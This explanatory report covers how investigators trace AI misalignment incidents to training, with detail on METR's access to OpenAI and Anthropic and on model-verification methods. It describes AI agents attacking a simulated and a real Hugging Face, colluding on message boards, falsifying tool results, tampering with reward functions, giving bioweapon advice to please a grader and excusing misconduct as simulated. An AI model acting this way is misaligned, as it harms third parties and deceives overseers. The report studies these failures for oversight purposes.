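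Anthropic then tested the variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model had to find a flag, and the only way to get it was to break into a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use the access token leaked by the upload to read private data. Anthropic made each step easy to measure the model's willingness rather than its skill. The model could also find a message board where other agents had left instructions for the attack.

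The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did. The error bar on the 38% extends from about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with a sample of around 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, any one of them could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6%, but the difference between the variant and those models is much too large to be chance.

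In other tests, the variant tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. OpenAI calls behaviour "reward-seeking" when it depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. That description also fits the agents in the real attack, because they put a lot of effort into fooling a grader that didn't exist.

So cheating in training can produce a model that is willing to carry out this kind of attack. This is a plausible explanation for what OpenAI's agents did, but the experiment used another company's model. The variant was also trained on a high concentration of flawed environments. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in the spring, it flagged over 10% of them for problems that ranged from exploitable scoring to broken tasks. Training several variants with different proportions of flawed tasks would show whether a more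 realistic proportion has the same effect. Some of the change could also come from additional RL of any kind, and an equal amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments would control for that.

The experiment provides less evidence about Mythos 5, which was the most harmful model in the capture-the-flag test but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, but it has not confirmed this. It also doesn't believe that cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

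### Emergent misalignment

The variant's cheating spread to behaviour well outside its training tasks. Betley and colleagues had reported a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity.

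The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The experiment's best feature was its control, in which the researchers trained on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code must have mattered.

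A chatbot's violent advice could therefore come from programming examples that contain no violence. An investigator who searched the training data for similar advice would miss them.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new benchmark for the effect, outlines three explanations from earlier research: that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, that the model responds to the intent or context implied by the data, and that the training process itself favours broad changes. The evidence for each comes from a different mix of models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

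Nadaf tested the persona explanation on a model with 14 billion weights. He gave the model the same text attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions associated with the persona. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

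This is unusually strong evidence because it works in both directions. However, removing the persona also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so there may have been nothing left to spread. When Nadaf repeated the comparison of insecure and educational code, the original result was, if anything, reversed. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%. An investigator can't assume a famous result will hold for the model under investigation.

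There is also some evidence that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites research finding that a general tendency to misbehave fits narrow harmful data more stably, and with lower loss, than a tendency confined to the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

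Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A retraining experiment therefore needs a benign control. Without one, an investigator who trained a model on suspicious data and saw it get worse might blame the content for an effect that almost any fine-tuning would have caused.

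Domingues and colleagues used such controls for 12 of the 13 datasets they tested, keeping the prompts and replacing the bad answers with good ones. The controls showed almost no misalignment. They also scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. So a suspected cause that reproduces only the overall rate of a failure is a weaker match than one that reproduces the same pattern of misbehaviour.

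### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can still behave differently, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Developers control these choices with a number called a seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained sets of five models that differed only in their seeds. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than the original, so the direction of the effect was reliable, but its size depended on the seed.

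Variation between seeds can exceed the effect being measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, changing only the seed moved one model's accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or training method did. But the model always reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, so some behaviours are much more stable than others. The paper recommends one extra run, repeating the unchanged training with a new seed, before trying any ablations.

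More testing can't replace more training. Suppose a developer trains each of two branches *k* times and gives each branch *n* tests in total. If *a* is the standard deviation between training runs and *b* the standard deviation between tests of one model, the standard error of the difference between the branches is roughly

√[2(*a*²/*k* + *b*²/*n*)].

For a ten-point scale like Anthropic's, plausible but invented values might be *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.5. With one training run and 60 tests per branch, the standard error is 0.84, so a difference of 1.3 points would not be very convincing. Increasing the tests to 6,000 per branch reduces the standard error only to 0.71. Training each branch three times, with 60 tests of each model, reduces it to 0.49.

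Anthropic describes the branch with more alignment environments as significantly better than Mythos 5. But it reports only one model per branch, and testing those two models repeatedly can't show how much the results would differ if the training were run again. The same uncertainty affected its release decision, because it couldn't tell whether the slightly worse scores of the version without alignment environments were just ordinary variation.

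Using one seed for both branches doesn't solve this problem. Domingues and colleagues trained each model and its control with the same seed and argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the difference. The shared seed removes some sources of variation, but the two models learn from different answers and may respond differently to the same order of examples. Only repeating the pair with other seeds would show how stable the difference is. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that few researchers do this with large models because of the cost.

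### From a possible cause to the actual one

Even if a model trained on a suspected cause misbehaves as the original did, the original may have learned the behaviour from something else. To find out what happened in the original run, the developer has to repeat that run without the suspected cause and see whether the failure becomes rarer.

Nautiyal did this with the planted response to "frobnitz". Retraining without the attempts that earned bonus rewards lowered the response rate by 35 percentage points in one run, while removing random attempts had no such effect. But the model still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time, because it had already learned the association from ten warm-up examples. An investigator who only confirmed that the rewards mattered might have missed those examples, which were the larger source.

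Like a prompt edit, an ablation can miss a real cause if something else is enough to produce the same behaviour. To find such a cause, the investigator would have to remove several groups of tasks together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of suspected groups.

Branching late in training saves money but can test only what happened after the branch. Suppose a developer suspects that the failure came from tasks it introduced on day 20 of a 60-day RL run. To remove their influence completely, the developer has to go back to day 19 and repeat the remaining 41 days. If the earliest surviving checkpoint is from day 30, the model has already trained on those tasks for ten days, and the developer must start again from the beginning or settle for a weaker test.

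Training again also requires the original tasks and graders. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the environments in which Mythos 5 excused misconduct by claiming its surroundings were simulated. These changes are sensible for future models, but unless the company kept the old versions, it can no longer repeat the training that Mythos 5 received.

With those versions and an early enough checkpoint, Anthropic could test the most obvious suspected cause, the faulty website and application tasks. It would train several branches with those tasks and several without them, then give all of them the capture-the-flag test. If the branches trained without the faulty tasks did severe harm much less often, that would be better evidence about the origin of Mythos 5's recklessness than anything Anthropic has published. If they did just as much harm, Anthropic could largely rule out those tasks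 as a necessary cause.

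## What access outside investigators have been given

Nobody outside Anthropic could run that experiment, because it requires Mythos 5's checkpoints, training tasks and graders. An outside investigator can use only what the developer agrees to share. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR after their 2026 incidents, but on quite different terms.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays open |
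|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | How often it fails in a given situation, and which changes to the prompt matter | What happened in the incident itself |
| Transcripts with raw reasoning | What the agent read, wrote and did | How typical that run was |
| Staff interviews | How the company made its records, and what it never wrote down | Whether the staff are right |
| Weights | What the model represented internally | Where the tendency came from |
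| Training data and records | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training, and how it scored | Whether it caused the failure |
| Retraining | Whether the failure becomes rarer without a suspected cause | Causes that nobody thought to test |

An investigator who can only query a model can compare its failure rate in different situations, but comparing the rate under different training requires retraining the model, or at least having a suitable pair of checkpoints.

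The table is ordered roughly from what developers share most readily to what they share least, but an investigator may get a later item without an earlier one. For example, METR read raw reasoning that OpenAI doesn't normally release, but couldn't query the model that had written most of it.

Outside investigators may also be querying a different system from the one in the incident. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, but few people have the access to Mythos 5 needed to replay it there. Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights, but Anthropic found that its classifiers would have blocked the attack. Replaying the transcript on Fable 5 might therefore reveal a lot about the classifiers and little about the weights. Classifiers also interfered with METR's analysis at OpenAI until the company supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

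### What METR asked for

On July 28, 2026, METR described what an independent investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face attack would need. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

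METR first asks about the behaviour itself, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It then asks whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

To answer these questions, METR says investigators should be able to:

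- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for instance to count similar incidents during training.

Ablations would help with a deeper investigation. METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

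Even this much access might not produce an answer, as Anthropic found when it searched its own training episodes.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and METR reached an agreement the day after METR published its list. They planned a two-day visit, and OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total.

| What METR had asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the sealed internal model |
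| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 with raw reasoning, nearly all from July 7 or later |
| Staff interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Classifiers over training data, and ablations | Neither, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the sealed model either.

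OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in credits and raised the limit on METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If 1,300 transcripts average five million tokens each, an invented but plausible figure, one pass through them takes about 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. With only six days on site, the time each pass takes largely determines how many questions investigators can ask about the whole collection.

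METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions on METR's own list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The agreement excluded three of METR's other topics: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies.

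So the agreement included a question about how the situation contributed but none about how training did. METR could report that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, but it couldn't investigate whether a differently trained model would have given up instead. A reader who saw only the seven answers might conclude that the test was the main cause, although nobody had compared its effect with that of training.

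OpenAI also chose the dates. It said it started the period on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and ended it on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's account both support the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope.

In the interviews, researchers still gave some information about the excluded topics, mentioning the agents' training in collaboration and their earlier message boards. METR could report these remarks but couldn't follow them up. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the sealed model, and METR couldn't examine whether that model might have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data.

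The scale of the incident partly made up for METR's inability to run the model. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In an ordinary incident with one agent, investigators would need reruns to estimate such a rate. But these agents were recruiting one another, and all of them had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating, so the rate is weak evidence of what one of them would have done alone. METR could have tested that with access to the model.

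### Two views of the OpenAI investigation

METR wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". It praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own investigation, answering METR's questions and sharing more data on request.

Critics were glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They objected that the agreement excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, as well as the questions about training and wider patterns.

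METR's own list supports the critics on scope, since it includes the questions about training and patterns that the agreement left out. In METR's favour, it had said a narrow investigation could be a useful first step, and six days isn't enough to search the training data seriously. The praise is reasonable as long as a second investigation follows and this one doesn't become the standard.

If OpenAI had held METR to the original two days instead of allowing extra visits, METR would have published an account based on far fewer transcripts, with no mention of the falsified tool results. METR had pointed out the gaps, but OpenAI could choose whether to fill them.

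METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It relies on good relations with developers, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Outside readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without these pressures.

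The redactions were fairly modest. METR's private report included over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and METR replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. According to METR, the public report discloses any other redaction that was important to its conclusions. The paraphrases still leave readers with less evidence, because judging whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule can depend on its exact words.

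### Anthropic's broader terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on September 9, 2026, along with its own assessment of its four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

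Access to other transcripts matters most for judging how a model is disposed to behave. With only the seven runs from the four incidents, METR could describe what the models did but not how often they did such things.

METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Eight weeks from the announcement was November 4, and METR's publication list, *Updates*, included no report on the incidents as of November 23. An extension or a later start could explain this. For now, Anthropic's statements are the public's only source of information about the training behind these incidents.

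In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. The team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged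 material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but Anthropic chose to invite METR, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners for writing something it dislikes.

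If METR's tools include the ones Anthropic used for its September assessment, METR could rerun the incidents and search the training episodes itself. It could also try tests that Anthropic hasn't reported, such as comparing the scores of training attempts with and without the simulation excuse. Besides access, an ablation would take a lot of computing power, which Anthropic would have to supply.

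### The November redactions

The first major report after that announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a developer can still withhold. It is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about the incidents, but it is relevant here because METR had unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI.

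METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

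The table shows where the gaps are, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning. That is a particular problem because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from this report, a broader power than the redaction terms it had announced three weeks earlier allowed. Work on the report had begun in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's future reports will show whether the narrower terms matter much in practice.

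Companies have redacted little from reports based on less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also says that the companies made no important redactions beyond those it notes.

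These few cases suggest that evaluators with more access can publish less of their evidence. That would be a problem for tracing failures to training. A developer can release the transcript of an attack, as Anthropic did with the PyPI incident, without revealing much about how it builds models. But evidence about the cause would include the mix of training tasks, the reward design and the ablation results, all of which competitors would like to see. An investigator might therefore establish the cause but be able to publish only the conclusion.

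### The developers' reasons

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real. On the first, a detailed account of how an agent escaped its sandbox could help someone build another that does the same.

Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's premises and use its laptops.

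Privacy would matter more in a case involving a consumer chatbot. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents took place in the companies' own tests, so the transcripts contain few conversations with customers. An investigator looking into a chatbot's harmful advice would need to read the user's conversation, which may be the most private one that person has had. Using a comparison group would require reading other people's conversations too.

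All three concerns justify limiting what an investigator publishes more than what the investigator examines. METR's staff can read a confidential training record without publishing it. Trade secrets therefore don't fully explain why OpenAI's agreement left out the origins of the behaviour, although the shortage of time may.

### Dependence on an invitation

METR takes no payment from the companies for these investigations, though it accepts free use of their models. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive financially without a developer's goodwill. But it would still need access, which only the developer can grant.

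Despite this dependence, METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

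*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which private access helped METR correct the public account. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

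METR's frankness about its investigations can't correct for the ones that never take place. Suppose that 20 serious incidents occur and that training is the main cause of ten. Developers invite outsiders to examine two of the incidents caused mainly by training and eight of the others. Even if every investigation is flawless, training will be the main cause in 20% of the publicly investigated incidents, when the true figure for all incidents is 50%.

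Those numbers are invented, and there is no direct evidence that developers choose this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR investigate very embarrassing incidents. But Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack secret. An incident that only the developer knows about is a harder test. Anthropic did disclose incidents it had found in its own records, though it began looking for them after OpenAI's disclosure.

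Readers of an evaluator's report have even less leverage than the evaluator. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The company refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

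## Open-weight and closed models compared

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, so outsiders could study the model without asking permission. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested it the same month. Researchers investigated its shortcuts, and DeepSeek R1's deliberate failures on a maths test, without having to negotiate terms with either developer.

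Kimi and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download the finished weights. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. A few developers release much more than weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release by the Allen Institute for AI that includes every training stage, checkpoint and data point, and mentions Marin and Apertus as other fully open projects. A deployer can also change open weights, which divides the evidence between the original developer and the deployer.

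| Who holds the evidence | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open | Open-weight, modified by a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone has the original; the deployer has the modified version |
| Raw reasoning text | Developer; users may see only a summary | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Deployer |
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Anyone | Developer has the original data; the deployer has its own additions |
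| Earlier checkpoints | Developer | Mostly the developer | Anyone | Developer and deployer each have their own, if they saved any |
| Incident logs | Developer, and any deployer using its service | Each deployer, if it kept any | Each deployer, if it kept any | Deployer, if it kept any |

### What the weights allow

An investigator who has downloaded a model's weights can test the same version for as long as the files survive. They can also record and alter the model's activations, or train it further to see what changes. With R1, researchers could read the full reasoning and delete sentences from it before letting the model continue. An outsider may have much less access to a hosted model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes an audit designed for an auditor who sees only summaries of the reasoning.

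Open weights also help settle disagreements, because anyone who doubts the R1 result can repeat the experiment. Researchers can repeat the disputed experiments on o3 only while OpenAI still offers that model.

Even with open weights, repeating an experiment may not produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that outputs can vary even on one's own hardware with the temperature set to zero, when the model should always choose the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and all the text after that may differ. Investigators therefore still need many runs.

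### What the weights leave out

The Kimi researchers found a real tendency towards less effort, but they couldn't determine from the weights whether Moonshot's reinforcement learning had rewarded it. They would have needed the training tasks and scores, which open-weight developers usually keep private.

With a fully open model, they could have tested successive checkpoints, as *Trust, but Don't Verify* did with Olmo 3, and then searched the data from the stage where the habit appeared. The Olmo 3 release also includes a 7-billion-parameter model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If that model has the habit too, the skipped stages aren't needed to produce it.

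The largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion weights, and companies probably give such models far fewer demanding agent tasks than they give Claude or GPT, so outsiders may have the best evidence about the models least likely to cause a serious incident.

Open weights don't guarantee a record of the incident either. The Kimi and R1 researchers built their own test environments, so they had complete transcripts. In a real incident, the transcript would be on the deployer's computer, if the deployer had saved it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model. If 1,000 companies run the same model and each sees one strange deletion a year, they may all dismiss it as a glitch. A developer serving all 1,000 from its own systems might notice the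 pattern.

The deployer may also have changed the model by compressing its weights to save memory, removing its safety training or fine-tuning it on the deployer's own data. Narrow fine-tuning can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, so the deployer's data could have caused the failure even if nothing in it resembles the failure.

An investigator who has both the original and the modified model can apply the swap test. If the modified version fails far more often than the original, the deployer's changes account for most of the failures. Zephyr-7B-β, for example, which Hugging Face built from a Mistral model, is easy to test this way because the original, an intermediate checkpoint and the final version are all public. A bank that fine-tunes a model for its own customers, by contrast, has little reason to publish anything.

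### When a developer withdraws a model

A closed developer can hold the weights, training records and transcripts from many customers in one place. This allowed OpenAI to connect the goblins to a particular reward and Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts, but no outsider could do either for Kimi.

But outsiders can lose access to a closed model at any time. They had only about two days to test the flattering version of GPT-4o with its original system prompt before OpenAI began rolling back the update. The rollback protected users, but it also removed the version anyone checking OpenAI's explanation would have wanted to test. A developer may keep the old weights, as OpenAI did with its sealed internal model, without letting anyone run them.

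A deployer that relies on a closed model can rerun a failure only until the developer retires that version. It should therefore collect several hundred reruns as soon as it discovers the failure, with and without the most suspicious parts of the prompt, even if nobody has time to analyse them yet. The deployer can't use the saved results to answer questions that come up later, but it will still have an estimate of the failure rate.

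A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Kind, a blogger, complains that OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users. If that happens during an investigation, the investigator might attribute a difference in outputs to the prompts when the change of model caused it.

### Matching a model to an output

An outsider who receives a model for testing needs some assurance that it is the same model that caused the harm. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a service can differ from what its provider advertises. The provider may use a smaller model, compress the weights, skip layers, shorten the context, change a hidden prompt, reduce the reasoning or return a cached answer.

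*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the problem formally. The advertised model gives a reply *y* to a prompt *x* with probability *P*ₛₚₑ꜀(*y* | *x*), and the service gives it with probability *P*ₐ꜀ₜᵤₐₗ(*y* | *x*). The auditor has to decide from samples whether the two distributions are the same. An incident investigator has a harder task, because they may have only one transcript from the original system.

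For open weights, the first step is to compare hashes. Changing any part of a file almost certainly changes its hash, so matching hashes mean that two people have the same file. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that uses many open models, records a hash for each one. A hash is more precise than a name, since a publisher can replace a model's files without changing its name.

Matching hashes don't prove that the deployer ran that file on the day of the incident. To prove that, the deployer needs a hash recorded when the software loaded the model, preferably in a log it can't edit later. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because compressing the weights changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically.

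With access to the weights, an investigator can also use the transcript itself. For two candidate models *A* and *B*, the evidence in favour of *A* is

log *R* = Σ log [*P*_A(*y*ₜ | context) / *P*_B(*y*ₜ | context)],

where the sum covers every token *y*ₜ that the model wrote. If *A* wrote the text and each token favours it by an average of only 0.01, then 1,000 tokens give log *R* = 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. The 0.01 is invented, and two nearly identical versions would need a much longer transcript. The method also needs the full context and sampling settings, and it can't identify a third model that nobody thought to include.

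*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses more information by storing a compact fingerprint of the activations during a run. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. As Song points out, checking such fingerprints requires the weights and the full context, which customers of a closed model don't have. An evaluator working inside the company might have both. If the developer had deposited the fingerprints with a third party at the time of the incident, the evaluator could compare them with those of the model supplied for testing.

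Outsiders without the weights have to rely on behaviour. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how often it chooses each available tool, since many services discard an agent's text when the agent calls a tool. The test detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs of models. When an honest provider had added a system prompt, it raised a false alarm 7% of the time. If 100 providers all added system prompts and only one secretly substituted a model, the test would flag that provider and about seven honest ones, so a positive result is a reason to ask for better evidence.

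### Cryptographic proof

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which lets a closed provider prove which model produced a reply without revealing the weights. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. After the model replies, the provider repeats the computation and records its steps.
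3. The provider generates a zero-knowledge proof that those steps used the committed weights and led to that output.
4. Anyone with the commitment, input, output and proof can check it on an ordinary processor.

The provider should publish the commitment before any incident. Otherwise it could, in principle, train a substitute model to reproduce the disputed reply and commit to that instead.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check. Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest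 load tested. This is still a large improvement on the best zero-knowledge methods, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) put at thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

Proving every reply is therefore impractical, but an investigator needs proofs only for the disputed ones. At FlashProve's measured speed of 110 tokens a second, five million tokens would take one GPU about 13 hours. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists more serious restrictions. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while an agent's next action may depend on hundreds of thousands. It also covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, but agents often choose tokens partly at random.

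FlashProve proves the computation of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. The served model uses ordinary rounding and may choose a different token in a near-tie. Song notes that an honest provider can't produce a proof when this happens, so a missing proof isn't good evidence of deception. FlashProve itself may also contain errors, since Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match.

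孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that a valid proof shows that a computation took place but can't rule out others. For example, a developer could prove that an agent produced 100 harmless replies and leave out the harmful one.

Song's alternative covers random sampling, hidden prompts and the arithmetic that the service really uses. To save computation, it checks only *k* randomly chosen pieces of the work. If a share σ of the pieces is wrong, the chance of catching at least one is

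1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the tokens are altered (σ = 0.5) and 105 are checked (*k* = 105), the chance of missing every altered token is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is negligible even if a dishonest provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. This is useful to a customer who suspects that a cheaper model wrote the whole reply. But if somebody altered five tokens out of 1,000, checking 105 would detect the change only about 41% of the time, and the provider could keep trying until a proof passed. Five tokens are enough to turn "do not delete" into an instruction to delete, so an investigator would need a stricter proof than most customers do.

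Specialised chips can instead sign a statement of what they ran, but then outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Still, developers have their own reasons to improve these methods. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving a model's version as technically feasible and notes that it would help developers detect tampering by insiders. It would also let outside evaluators check whether their results apply to the model customers use.

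### What outsiders can find out

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, and the customer gives an outside investigator the prompt but no internal records. If the model is closed, the investigator can measure how often the currently available version deletes files and which circumstances affect that rate. The warning-shot essay describes such a test on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model that often cheated at puzzles. The cheating was very hard to stop with prompting, but most of it disappeared when the researchers had the model play against a human. Explaining where that pattern came from would require Google's training records.

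If the agent runs on unmodified open weights, the investigator can also check whether the model represented the files as valuable before deleting them, and other researchers can repeat the work. With a fully open model, the investigator could also search the training data for similar deletions and, with enough money, retrain the model without them. If the deployer modified the weights, the investigator first needs the deployer's copy. Comparing it with the original could show whether the deployer introduced the tendency to delete files. If the original behaves the same way, the investigator needs the original developer's records to trace the cause further.

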